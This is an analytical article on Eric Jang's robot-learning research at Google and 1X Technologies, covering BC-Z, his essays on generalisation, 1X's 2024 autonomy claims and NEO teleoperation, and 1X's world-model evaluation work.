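# Eric Jang at 1X Technologies: the robot-learning work, the 2024 autonomy claims and the essays

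## From Google robotics to 1X: the idea Jang brought

Eric Jang is a machine-learning researcher who works on robots. He was at Google from 2016 to 2022 and then led artificial intelligence at 1X Technologies, a maker of humanoid robots, until January 2026. In both jobs he pursued the idea that general-purpose robots will get their behaviour from neural networks trained on large amounts of data, rather than from hand-written code.

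Google hired Jang straight from Brown University, where he had studied computer science and applied mathematics. In his farewell post, *Leaving Google Brain* (2022), he thanked the robotics team for taking a chance on someone without a PhD. Jang summarized the team's research as applying a lesson from image recognition and translation to robots: rich data, simple learning algorithms and a lot of computing power beat hand-designed systems.

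1X began in 2014 as Halodi Robotics, in the Norwegian town of Moss. According to Segal's *1X* (2025), a profile for the research arm of the investor Contrary, the company spent its first years on motors and cable-driven joints that would make a robot safe to touch. Its first robot, EVE, had two arms and a wheeled base. In March 2022, Halodi agreed to supply 140 EVEs to the security company ADT. Jang joined the next month as vice president of AI. Halodi then had about 40 people in Norway and 2 in Texas. Jang was the only employee in California, and for a few months he worked from a garage with the first person he hired. The company had taken the name 1X by March 2023, when it announced $23.5 million of new funding led by the OpenAI Startup Fund (1X, 2023).

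By the time Jang left, 1X employed hundreds of people and had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. His AI team worked on the networks that control NEO, the company's later two-legged home robot, and on simulation and the data collection system. The team also trained controllers for the robot's whole body by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward.

### Two ways to open a door

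Suppose a robot has to push open a meeting-room door. Classical robotics divides the job into three stages. Perception software uses the camera image to compute where the door is and which way it swings. Planning software works out a path through the doorway that avoids the frame, and control software turns the path into motor commands. Engineers can write and test each stage separately, which makes faults easier to locate. But if the first stage puts the door a few centimetres from its true position, the planning software will base the path on the wrong position.

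End-to-end learning replaces all three stages with a single neural network. The network is a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Several times a second, it takes in a camera image and outputs a small movement. To collect training data, a person repeatedly opens doors with the robot by remote control (teleoperation), while a computer records each image with the movement the person commanded at that moment. Training adjusts the network until its output for each recorded image is close to the person's movement. This method is called imitation learning. No code describes a door frame, so the policy has to learn about door frames from the demonstrations.

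Jang (2021), in *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots*, a talk from March of that year, gave three reasons for preferring end-to-end learning. It already worked better in speech and image recognition. Animals get by on shortcuts that skip the full computation. A honeybee, for example, slows for landing by keeping the image ahead of it expanding at a constant rate. And people cannot describe their own skills precisely enough to program them. Jang illustrated this last point with spreading jam on toast. A programmer would break the task into scooping, depositing and spreading, and would then need extra code for an empty jar, an unplugged toaster, and the end slice of the loaf. Jang thought writing all of this out was "utterly hopeless" in a kitchen. He also admitted that end-to-end learning still performed worse than classical control on some tasks, and that its failures were hard to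 trace. He had once found that his training data included a five-minute recording of a robot doing nothing.

### BC-Z

Jang's main test of the idea at Google was BC-Z, a project that ran from 2018 to 2021. Jang, Irpan and colleagues (*BC-Z*, 2022) asked whether one policy, trained on many tasks, could carry out a command for a task nobody had demonstrated.

Seven operators collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 table-top tasks on 12 robots, about 125 hours of robot time. An operator stood behind the robot and moved its arm with virtual-reality controllers. In the first 11,108 demonstrations, a person performed the whole task. In the other 14,769, the partly trained policy ran the robot, and the operator could take over with an override switch whenever a mistake seemed near. The team then retrained the policy on all the data collected so far, and went through this cycle 16 times. The corrections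 showed the policy how to recover after drifting off course, which clean performances rarely do. With the total number of episodes held equal, making half the dataset corrections raised success on eight training tasks from 23% to 47%.

A language model that Google had trained earlier, and that the team left unchanged, converts a command such as "place grapes in red bowl" into 512 numbers, *z*. These adjust the part of the network that processes the camera image. Wherever that part computes a feature *F* of the image, an added layer replaces it with γ(*z*)·*F* + β(*z*), so the command scales some features up and others down. Ten times a second, the network outputs a change in the gripper's position and angle, and how far the gripper should close. It predicts ten steps ahead, but the robot executes only the first before taking a new image.

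The robot succeeded 32% of the time on tasks absent from training, with four or five distracting objects on the table. (The paper's text gives 29 such tasks, but its results table lists 28.) Success varied widely by task, with 82% for putting a sponge in a tray, 75% for putting grapes in a red bowl and zero for picking up the red bowl. The abstract gives the better-known figure of 44% on 24 tasks, an average that excludes every task on which the robot never succeeded. The count of 24 matches the easier runs, which had a single distracting object and averaged 38% across all tasks. When the command was a video of a person doing the task, success fell to 4%.

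The robot usually moved towards the correct objects. Most failures came in what the team called the "last centimetre", where the gripper did not close, did not let go, or narrowly missed the target when releasing. Even on 21 of the tasks it had trained on, the policy succeeded only 40% of the time when given a sentence as its command, and 42% when given a plain task label. Having to understand a sentence therefore lowered the success rate only slightly, and dexterity was the larger problem.

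The best evidence for pooling data across tasks came from one task, putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl. A policy trained only on that task's 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 5% of the time, while one trained on all 100 tasks succeeded 52% of the time. The low single-task result seems to be due to variation in the setup, because in a simulated version where every object started in the same place, 37 demonstrations were enough for 97% success.

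The method already worked well for a narrower job. The team trained a separate policy to open meeting-room doors, using 12,000 real demonstrations and 36,000 simulated ones. It opened the 24 doors it had trained on 87% of the time and four new doors 94% of the time, though four doors are too few to conclude that unfamiliar ones are easier. The task was also simpler than it sounds, because the policy steered only the robot's base, not its arm.

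All this is now history, and Jang has made his own claim about its place in it. In January 2026 Jang listed the ingredients that BC-Z shares with today's vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take images and an instruction and put out robot actions:

- success on language commands absent from training
- human corrections while the policy runs
- prediction of several future actions at once
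- keypoints that help guide the hand
- a simple image network that the command adjusts from within

The list is a fair description, but Jang's word "pioneered" is generous for some of it. The correction method and the adjusting layers came from earlier work by others, as the BC-Z paper acknowledges. This Week in Robotic Learning's *A guide to VLAs* credits the breakthrough to RT-1, a Google model from December 2022, and the VLA itself to RT-2, from July 2023. RT-2 started from a network already trained on images and text from the internet. In BC-Z, only the sentence encoder was pretrained, and its image processing had to be trained on robot data. Training datasets have also grown. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), Jang put a typical one at tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation and millions of hours of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of a person doing a task.

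Jang's last large project at Google, which he co-led, was SayCan. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), a language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be for a request. The system multiplied that score by an estimate of the skill's chance of success at that moment, then ran the skill with the highest result. Given 101 requests in a real office kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 81% of them and completed the plan for 60%. Most of the skills were learned by imitation, as in BC-Z, but the estimates of success came from reinforcement learning, which Jang had by then argued against as a way to absorb data.

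### "Just Ask for Generalization"

Jang makes that argument in his October 2021 essay *Just Ask for Generalization*. He starts from the premise that large, diverse data does more for generalisation (success in situations absent from training) than clever model design. If so, the best method is the one that gets diverse data into a large network fastest. Supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, does this very well, and imitation learning is one form of it.

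Reinforcement learning has no right answers to copy, so to improve a policy it has to estimate the policy's average performance across all starting situations, and then which changes to its actions would help. Both estimates take many trials, and training needs fresh ones at every update. In a formula he called hand-wavy, Jang multiplied the number of trials by the variety of starting situations and the variety of possible actions. For a robot with millions of tasks, the result is prohibitively large. Versions that learn from stored data avoid the fresh trials, but they train a network partly on its own estimates, which tends to make training unstable. Colleagues who had tried two such methods on large robot problems found them harder to get working than plain imitation.

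Jang proposes learning all policies instead of searching for the best one. Researchers would collect behaviour of every quality, label each piece with a description *g* of what it achieved, and train one network to predict the action *a* from the situation *s* and the description, *p*(*a* | *s*, *g*). To give the robot a job, they would set *g* to the result they want. The description can be a score, but Jang prefers a sentence because sentences combine freely. Two months later, in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), he took this further and suggested that language models might let researchers "bolt generalization" onto robotics.

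Jang's idea depends on whether a network will deliver a result that is rare or missing in its data simply because someone asks for it. His evidence came mostly from games and simulated control. A StarCraft program, for instance, did better when it imitated players of all levels, with their skill as an input, than when it imitated only experts. BC-Z supports a weaker version of the idea. It showed that a robot can sometimes combine known actions and objects in new ways, but it did not test asking the robot to do a task better than its demonstrators. The researcher Igor Mordatch, who reviewed a draft, raised the harder problem of getting large models to do what people actually want. Jang proposed the same recipe of running the model, labeling its outputs by how well they matched various goals, training on the labels, and asking for the preferred goal. He conceded that this "sounds flippant"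 but thought such simple ideas deserved more serious attention.

### Real data, simulation and the choice of Halodi

BC-Z also changed Jang's mind about simulation. In 2018 he had opposed it, reasoning that real rooms are already messy and a real Rubik's cube can be bought, whereas a simulated cube that turns properly can take weeks to build. By September 2021, in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, he had reversed himself because measuring a robot's success rate precisely takes so many trials. The uncertainty of a success rate *p* after *N* trials is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*N*). At a true rate of 50%, it takes 5,000 trials to measure one policy under one set of conditions to within about 1.4 percentage points. The new-door figure in BC-Z rests on 80 runs. A robot meant for thousands of situations would need more testing than any laboratory can do, so Jang wanted to move as much of it as possible into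 software. One option he listed was a world model, a network that learns from recorded data to predict what will happen next, so that researchers can test a policy in it instead of on a real robot.

He did not conclude that real data mattered less, which helps explain his next job. In *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2022), he compared the options he had considered, including OpenAI, Tesla, a large technology company and a company of his own. He most wanted a technical lead of several years. He was tempted by language models because they generalised best, but he thought that crowded field would develop much the same without him. He estimated that Halodi's hardware was about five years ahead of its rivals'. A humanoid robot can go where people go and handle what they handle, so it could collect data that isn't available online, and he expected such data to become a lasting advantage. He aimed to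 do useful work for customers in one year, solve robotic manipulation in five, and achieve artificial general intelligence in twenty.

Jang has since revised part of this bet. He used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation from customers' houses, but by September 2026 he thought most of the learning could come from other sources, with a small amount of data from the robot itself. He acknowledged the commercial risk from the start, saying that he knew of no general-purpose robot company that had succeeded and that several had begun with that mission but narrowed it to something duller.

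Jang favored human-shaped robots before he joined 1X. For a November 2020 post, he filmed himself opening a bag of dates and counted about 14 separate skills in 36 seconds. He concluded that only an adult-sized humanoid with two legs and five-fingered hands could do everything people do at home. EVE, the robot he later worked with, had wheels instead of legs. In the same post, he warned against assuming that a robot seen doing chores in one house could do them in any house.

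Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, reported that with this approach, the people at 1X who collected demonstrations now trained the robot's skills themselves. They could soon see whether their data was good and how much more of it a task needed.

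## The 2024 videos: what "all neural networks" meant

In early February 2024, 1X released a video of skills that these operators had trained. In one continuous shot, EVE robots sort objects, work a window and connect themselves to a charger with their grippers. New Atlas wrote that EVE looked "oddly undergunned" beside rival humanoids because it rolled on wheels and lacked humanlike hands. The video stood out for how 1X controlled the robots.

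1X wrote that a single neural network controlled every behaviour in the video. The network takes in camera images and puts out commands for the wheels, torso, head, arms and gripper ten times a second. 1X also said the video used no teleoperation, computer graphics, cuts, sped-up footage or scripted playback, which are common ways to make a robot look more capable on film. In scripted playback, a robot repeats a stored movement without using camera images, so it succeeds only if every object is exactly where the programmer left it.

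Jang answered questions about the shoot in IEEE Spectrum's *Everything You Wanted to Know About 1X's Latest Video* (2024). The magazine judged the video "more or less an honest one". Jang said the crew had shot about ten takes of more than a minute each, mainly because 1X was still learning how to coordinate a film crew. He counted about 17 robots, plus others that stood still. The robots worked slowly because a policy trained by imitation copies its demonstrators' pace.

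Floppy and transparent objects had needed no special training. A classical system has to work out an object's exact shape before grasping it, which is difficult if the object bends or lets light through, but EVE's network skips that step. A green toy block, shaped like the zigzag piece in Tetris, was harder to pick up because the gripper can pinch it in several equally good ways. If half the demonstrations use one grip and half another, a network trained to minimize average error may aim between the two and achieve neither. Jang compared this to telling a car to swerve both ways around a tree at once.

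### From 30 robots to one door

1X trained a base model on demonstrations from 30 EVE robots. The data covered cleaning, tidying, picking up objects, and interacting with people and other robots. 1X then fine-tuned the base model for families of tasks, producing one model for doors in general and another for warehouse work. Finally, it fine-tuned those models for individual tasks, such as "open this specific door".

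Suppose a customer's building has a door that EVE has never opened. An operator drives the robot up to it by remote control, opens it several times, and uses the recordings to fine-tune the general door model. That model has already learned from many other door openings, so it only has to adapt to this door's handle and swing. According to 1X, adding a skill took a few minutes of data collection and training on a desktop graphics processor.

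The operators did all of this themselves. 1X called them "Software 2.0 Engineers", meaning people who tell a robot what to do through data instead of code. It hired them to collect demonstrations, train models on the data and evaluate the results, so the number of short skills no longer depended on the number of AI engineers. In *Data Engines for Humanoid Robots*, a talk at the University of Pennsylvania that March, Jang (2024) presented this as a no-code system for adding skills. He called the dataset "farm-to-table" because the people who gathered the data also trained models on it.

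This gave the operators fast feedback on their data, but they were evaluating their own work. Their judgments were adequate for deciding what to record next but are weaker evidence for outsiders, and 1X published no success rates with the video.

The training recipe also makes it hard to read "single" literally. If 1X fine-tuned one model for a warehouse task and another for a particular door, the robots in the video were probably running different networks. The claim makes more sense if each behaviour had a single network covering the whole path from camera to motors. That is still a substantial claim, and the one that matters for end-to-end learning, but it is much weaker than claiming one network for all behaviours. BC-Z had been more ambitious on this point, with one policy for 100 tasks.

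This limits how far the video supports Jang's larger thesis, which is about succeeding in situations absent from training. If an operator tunes a policy to one door and a crew then films it opening that door, the policy hasn't faced such a situation. The small amount of data doesn't prove much by itself either, because BC-Z's simulated test also needed very few demonstrations when the objects always started in the same place. The base model may well have made new skills easier to add, but 1X would have had to train the same skill with and without it to find out by how much, and the post contains no such comparison.

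### Voice commands and chained skills

Around June 2024, in 1X's *AI Update* on voice commands, Jang explained why the company was still using separate networks. He wrote that 1X had already merged many tasks into one goal-conditioned model, which takes the desired task as an input. But when such a model had fewer than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), adding data to fix one task often made the robot worse at others.

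This happens because all the tasks share the same parameters. Changes that improve the robot's grip on a cup, for example, can disturb values it needs to open a drawer. A larger network has more room for both skills but takes longer to train. Operators then wait longer to find out which demonstrations to collect next, and the system loses the fast feedback that justified it.

1X therefore kept its small models and let a person combine them by voice. The person gives a command in ordinary language, and the model for that skill controls the robot until the next command. Because the user doesn't need to know how many networks are involved, 1X could merge the skills gradually without changing the interface. While a single-task model controlled the robot, engineers could compare its actions with what a new multi-task model would have done, and switch to the new model once their actions matched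 closely enough.

Chaining skills is harder than performing them one at a time. A robot finishes its first skill in a slightly different place each time, and the second skill has to work from wherever it stopped. The second skill adds its own variation, so the third has to cope with even more.

Even without this effect, a chain of skills can fail often. If five skills each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed in a row only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Each skill would need to succeed about 98% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time. A real robot could do worse than 59%, because operators may never have demonstrated a skill from the awkward positions the previous skill leaves the robot in. It could also do better if somebody notices a failure and has the robot try again.

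Jang wrote of 1X's video that it was "not completely autonomous; humans are dictating when robots should switch tasks." The networks chose every movement, but a person decided when one skill was finished and what the robot should do next. Those are difficult decisions in a long chore. Jang was open about this, whereas in February 1X had called its robots "all autonomous" without explaining how each one got its task.

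A person gives these commands only now and then, so one operator can direct several robots, even from far away. Jang also wanted the commands as training data, because each one pairs what the robot saw with what a person thought it should do next. With enough of these pairs, he expected to have the commands chosen by a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. SayCan had used a language model for a similar task at Google two years earlier.

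### What a film can prove

An uncut film of a robot working without remote control proves that the behaviour is possible. Such proof had some value in early 2024. In *Leaving 1X*, Jang (2026) recalled that most researchers and investors in 2022 had doubted that end-to-end learning could ever be good enough, or that anyone could gather the data for it.

Viewers can't judge from a film how often the behaviour works. If a scene succeeds on only 20% of attempts, a crew that shoots ten takes still has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of getting at least one good one. Jang's explanation for the ten takes, an inexperienced production team, is perfectly believable, but viewers had no way to check how many takes had failed because of the robots.

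1X could have given them a better measure. Jang told IEEE Spectrum that the robot at the window was meant to open and close it repeatedly, which was "good for testing statistical significance". A simple count of attempts and successes at that window would have been more informative about reliability than the rest of the footage. Even then, viewers would not have known whether EVE could open a different window, or the same one a month later. (1X later found that a T-shirt-folding model got worse over 50 days.)

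### NEO meets the press

1X opened orders for its NEO home robot in late October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. Engadget's *1X Neo is a $20,000 home robot that will learn chores* reported that NEO was supposed to open doors, fetch things, and turn lights on and off by itself when deliveries began in 2026. For harder chores, the owner would book a session with a remote operator, who would see the home through the robot's cameras. The operators wore Quest 3 virtual-reality headsets, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

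Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously when The Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the voice that the Journal's reporter heard: "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled only two scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes, as NEO's own work. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, replied that every action marked as AI was "100% autonomous". He hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but had chosen to promise only what already worked. 1X made a stronger claim on its website, stating that "NEO works autonomously by default" and that a human expert could help with any chore it didn't know. The NESS (2025),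 a sceptics' site, replied that, according to early reports, this meant pretty much every domestic chore.

NEO gave another demonstration on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *We Met NEO, the Viral Humanoid Robot + HatGPT* (2025). With an operator in control, it shook hands, got a drink from the fridge and cleared a table fairly quickly. It struggled to pick things up off the floor, and someone had to step in to keep it from falling. The likely cause was poor calibration, perhaps made worse by the office Wi-Fi. Some of the robot's own weaknesses remain under remote control, so a failure with an operator in control is weak evidence about the policy.

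Børnich told the podcast that NEO, working alone, succeeded more than 90% of the time at opening doors and about 80% of the time at fetching objects. These are the chief executive's round numbers and don't come from a published test. If each step is independent, success rates of 90% for doors and 80% for fetching mean that NEO would complete about 65% of errands in which it has to open a door, fetch something and open the door again on the way back.

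Børnich argued that 1X should sell the robot anyway because it needed to learn in real homes. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he said, as quoted by Engadget. When an operator takes over a chore, the recording becomes a demonstration for the next round of training. Buyers of the first robots therefore had to accept that an operator would see inside their homes. They could approve each session, declare parts of the house off limits and have 1X blur people in the operator's view. The plan follows from imitation learning, though Jang has since concluded that home robots can learn most of what they need from other data.

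In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025), an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, thought 1X should make the remote operators the main product, because a remote cleaner could do useful work and bring in revenue long before the robot could manage alone. Crowe had never seen a humanoid complete a whole household chore. Doing the laundry, for instance, means emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting everything away, while most demonstrations show only a polished part of a chore.

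Robots have since become better at completing whole tasks, although a whole laundry day is still much longer than any task in the best recent test. In September 2026, 1X's rival Figure published results from 30 homes that its robots had never seen, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials. Token Runner noted that any trial in which a person had to intervene for safety counted as a failure.

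Figure also trained a version without its large dataset of human behaviour, keeping the task-specific data and network design the same. That version succeeded 9% of the time. The comparison is better evidence for Jang's thesis than anything in the EVE videos, because it isolates the effect of broad data and tests the robot in new places. Much work remains, though, since a home robot that fails almost half its chores would need constant supervision.

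Outsiders have had less evidence by which to judge NEO. In January 2026, 1X announced that a world model could control the robot, but a spokesperson would not say when NEO would ship or how many people had ordered one, according to TechCrunch's *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model*. Jang left 1X that month, describing the company as still getting NEO ready for the home.

In July, 1X demonstrated NEO's new hands, which screwed in a light bulb, assembled Lego and picked grapes. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) found the hardware impressive but thought everyday chores would still require reliable autonomy. Engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a WIRED interview relayed in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). Those were two of the methods 1X had expressly ruled out for its EVE video in 2024.

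Few robot makers are as explicit about autonomy as 1X was then. In October 2026, the site Token Runner looked at ten videos from robot makers and found that only three, all by Figure, had a clear statement that the robot was acting autonomously. Five had no such statement, one had partial labels, and the site could not check the one from 1X.

Børnich had planned to ship more than 10,000 NEOs in 2026. By July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the robot to reach American homes towards the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", although Børnich was promising home deliveries by the end of the year. Some 1X employees were already using defective NEO heads at home as voice assistants, and in a company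 video one of the heads found *The Lord of the Rings* on a television and played it.

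## Measuring the robots: 1X's world model

Even the people who build a robot have trouble measuring how well it works. In June 2023, Jang reviewed RoboCat, a DeepMind project that tested a single network on 253 simulated and real tasks with several kinds of robot arm. He admired the work but wrote that robotics research, "mine included, continues to be largely unreproducible". He suspected that another laboratory would get different results if it repeated the project with a bin of a different size.

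In one example from RoboCat's data, a robot arm had to fit parts into a board. One version of the network succeeded 38% of the time when the board's position varied, and 64% when DeepMind fixed the board to the centre of the workspace, although the network's real-world training data had no fixed boards. The board had been fixed in simulation, and the skill had probably carried over. Jang thought that bolting down a board probably affected performance more than any of the design choices researchers usually compare.

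In *1X World Model*, Monas and Jang (2024) showed that 1X had the same problem, with a T-shirt-folding model that got worse over 50 days. They explained that a policy can decline within days, even when the network is unchanged, because the background or lighting has changed slightly. Nobody can then repeat the earlier experiment under the same conditions.

A scaling law is a measured relation that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size, data or computing power. Developers of language models train a series of small models, plot how the error falls as model size increases, and extend the curve to estimate how well a much more expensive model will perform. Monas and Jang wrote that such curves justify the enormous spending on systems like ChatGPT, and that robotics would need its own scaling laws before it could have a similar breakthrough. In its slides for a 2025 contest,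 1X warned that a larger model or more data does not always help in robotics.

Unreliable tests can hide a scaling law. Suppose doubling the training data raises a robot's success rate from 60% to 65%. Each version would need about 750 attempts for that gap to be twice its standard error. Even then, the difference may be due to a change in lighting, such as someone replacing a lamp halfway through the tests.

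One easier alternative is to compare a policy's actions with a person's actions in recordings, but 1X found that this didn't reliably predict real performance. A policy that closes the gripper slightly too early may have a tiny error and still drop the cup, while a sensible path that differs from the demonstrator's has a large error. Physics simulators avoid the problem of a room that changes between tests, because engineers can reset them exactly. But building the simulated objects is still slow, an objection Jang had raised in 2018, and most simulators are designed for rigid objects. Monas and Jang gave opening a cardboard box of coffee filters and unscrewing a frozen jar of preserves as examples of tasks that are hard to simulate.

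### A simulator learned from video

1X's answer was a world model, one of the options Jang had listed in 2021. It predicts what the robot's cameras will see next from the robot's past observations and its actions. Over about a year, 1X had recorded thousands of hours of EVE robots working in homes and offices and interacting with people. The model learned from the video and the recorded actions, so nobody had to program by hand how a curtain hangs or a drawer slides.

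The model is useful for testing only if its predictions depend on the robot's actions. A model that shows a door opening whatever the robot does can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one. 1X therefore gave the model the same opening images with different action sequences. One sequence took EVE to the left door, another took it to the right door, and a third had it play air guitar. In a test with boxes, those the robot gripped rose with the gripper while the others stayed put. The model could also generate a complete T-shirt fold, which is difficult for a conventional simulator.

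Monas and Jang also published the model's failures. Objects changed shape or colour during handling, and some vanished. A spoon fell to the table when the gripper released it, but a plate stayed hanging in the air. When EVE stood in front of a mirror, its reflection did not copy its movements. Such errors matter in a test, since a robot can't pick up a cup that has disappeared. The published examples showed that the model could respond to actions, but 1X had not yet measured how often its predictions were right.

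### The World Model Challenge

To get outside help, 1X released more than 100 hours of EVE video, compressed into sequences of numerical codes, and announced a three-stage contest. In the compression stage, a model had to predict the codes of the next image. The more probability it gave to the correct codes, the lower its loss, and the first entry to reach a loss of 8.0 on a private test would win $10,000. The better of 1X's two starter models scored 8.79 on the public validation data, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *1xgpt*. In the sampling stage, which also had a $10,000 prize, entrants had to generate future images. In the last stage, which 1X cared about most, entrants would have to rank several policies from best to worst using only a world model.

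Ho and Monas (2024) announced the details of the second stage that November in *1X World Model*, while the first prize was still unclaimed. They released another 100 hours of video, this time uncompressed. In 2025 the research group OpenDriveLab included the challenge in its annual contests, with smaller prizes and with Jang among the organisers. A team from Duke won the first round. Team Revontuli, mostly from universities in Finland and Scotland, won the second, along with an innovation award. Both rounds scored only compression and sampling, so neither tested whether a world model could rank policies.

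*Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) describes how Revontuli adapted Wan 2.2, a general video generator with five billion parameters, to predict what the robot would see two seconds later. The contest scored the sampling stage by PSNR, a measure in decibels based on the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. Revontuli won with 23.0 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 7% of the full brightness range.

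The team found that it could raise its PSNR score by making the pictures blurrier. If the robot's arm might be in either of two places, a sharp picture of it in the wrong place has a large squared error, while a blurred picture covering both places has a smaller one. Averaging 20 predictions raised PSNR on the validation data from 22.6 to 24.9, but three other measures of image quality gave mixed results, and the two designed to reflect realism got worse. EVE's policies had a similar problem when they averaged two good ways to grip a block. Blur can make it hard to tell whether the robot has grasped a cup, and Mereu and colleagues left open which kind of prediction would be best for making decisions.

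The data has outlasted the contest. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), a paper from November, still cites the challenge datasets.

### Predicting success and failure

In June 2025, four of Jang's colleagues, Daniel Ho, Jack Monas, Juntao Ren and Christina Yu, addressed the ranking problem in 1X's technical report *Evaluating Bits, not Atoms*. They trained a world model first on web video and then on recordings of EVE and NEO. Given some opening images and a sequence of actions, the model generated a four-second clip and a number estimating how well the task was going. To train this estimate, 1X gave the final frame of each recorded attempt a value of +1 for success or −1 for failure, then worked backwards to calculate values for the earlier frames.

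This made it possible to measure success-prediction accuracy, meaning how often the model correctly says whether an attempt will succeed. Guessing gives 50%. 1X used three tasks:

- **Air fryer:** NEO pulls out the tray, drops in an object from a cutting board and pushes the tray back.
- **Arcade:** EVE picks up an object and drops it through an opening.
- **Shelf:** EVE follows a spoken-language command to move an object from one compartment to another and leave it upright.

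On the first two tasks, accuracy improved as 1X increased the training data from a tenth of its collection to all of it. When trained on little data, the model predicted that the whole air fryer would come off the counter when NEO pulled the tray, as if it were one solid object, but with more data it correctly predicted that the tray would slide out.

1X tested whether data from another task would improve predictions on the shelf task. A model trained on shelf data alone was right 63.06% of the time. Adding nearly seven times as much arcade data raised this to 71.17%. The improvement fits Jang's view that pooling data across tasks helps, as it had for the bottle-in-bowl task in BC-Z. But the test may have been small. The fewest attempts that could give both percentages is 111, with correct predictions rising from 70 to 79. If the test was that small, each percentage has a standard error of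 more than four points.

The most useful training data came from rollouts (runs of a policy attempting a task) in which the robot worked by itself, especially those that failed. A model trained on too few failures predicted success too often. In its clips, objects shifted into easier positions, the gripper caught things it should have missed, and obstacles interfered less than they should have. 1X also had operators fail on purpose by remote control, but these failures were too obvious to help, because a person pretending to miss a cup doesn't miss it the way a policy does. Robots that work unsupervised also collect more data than teleoperation can, so a company with many robots that often fail has a good supply of training data for its world model.

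### Choosing between policies

1X then checked the predictions against real robots. In each arcade test, EVE worked for ten minutes. An operator reset the object after three missed grasps in a row, or whenever the robot got into a position it couldn't recover from. In the double-blind comparisons, a computer picked a policy at random for each run, on the same robot in the same setting, and the team combined the results only afterwards. This left much less room for wishful judgment than in 2024, when operators evaluated their own skills.

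1X scored each policy by (successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts. With 30 successes, 2 resets and 50 attempts, the score is (30 − 6 + 15) / 50 = 0.78, compared with a plain success rate of 0.60. 1X wrote that the formula penalises human intervention and rewards frequent attempts, but as printed it doesn't reward frequent attempts. Dividing 0.3 × attempts by attempts always gives 0.3, so a slow robot gets the same bonus as a fast one, and a perfect robot scores 1.3. Because every policy gets the same bonus, the mistake doesn't change their ranking.

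The world model was generally right about which design would do better. It predicted better results for policies that received the robot's joint positions as an input and for policies with a larger image network, and both did better on the real robot. Its predictions of the size of the difference were less reliable. In a shorter post about the work, 1X (2025) said that for the joint-position test it had run the versions the world model predicted would do best and worst. Testing the extremes is a sensible way to save robot time, but the world model's predictions are more likely to match the real results there than among policies of similar quality.

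According to the report, a world model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible, given enough simulated attempts. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70% of successes and 70% of failures. If a policy's true success rate is *p*, the model will predict success in 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p* of its attempts. A real gap of 15 points therefore shrinks to 6 points in the predictions. For success rates near 50%, picking the better policy 90% of the time would take about 230 simulated attempts per policy, compared with about 37 on a real robot. The extra attempts are worthwhile because they are easy to run in simulation.

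The calculation assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes about both policies. If it overestimates a policy that grips cups by the rim, running more simulations will only make the wrong answer look more certain. The report gives neither a derivation of its 90% figure nor the number of simulated attempts behind it, so the figure is better read as an estimate than an experimental result.

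The evidence covers a small part of what a home robot would do. 1X measured prediction accuracy on three tasks, and it published real-robot comparisons only for the arcade task, which EVE performed at a fixed station. 1X built the robot, collected the data and ran all the tests. The model also struggled with objects absent from its training data, such as a potted plant, and small errors in the position of NEO's legs added up as it walked. The trouble with unfamiliar objects is particularly important because 1X hoped to use the model for such cases. If NEO failed with a customer's new coffee maker, engineers wanted to replay the situation in the model with every later policy to see whether any succeeded.

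### From judging policies to driving the robot

In January 2026, 1X changed how it used the world model. Until then, the model had predicted the video that would result from given actions, so engineers could judge a policy. Now it would generate a video of NEO doing a task, and a second network would work out the movements needed to reproduce what the video showed.

*From Video to Action*, a technical post by 1X (2026), describes the process. A user types a request such as "pull tissue", and NEO takes a picture of the scene. A video model with 14 billion parameters generates a five-second video of NEO carrying out the request. An inverse dynamics model then compares images eight frames apart and estimates the movements that would take the robot from one to the other, which NEO then performs.

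This design is attractive because its two parts need different data. The video model learned from web video, then from 900 hours of first-person video, and finally from 70 hours of NEO data, almost all of it picking things up and putting them down. The inverse dynamics model used 400 hours of robot recordings, including random movements. It doesn't need good demonstrations, because even an aimless wave of the arm shows how a movement changes the picture. 1X contrasted this with the tens of thousands of hours of robot data that it said vision-language-action models (VLAs) need for simple tasks.

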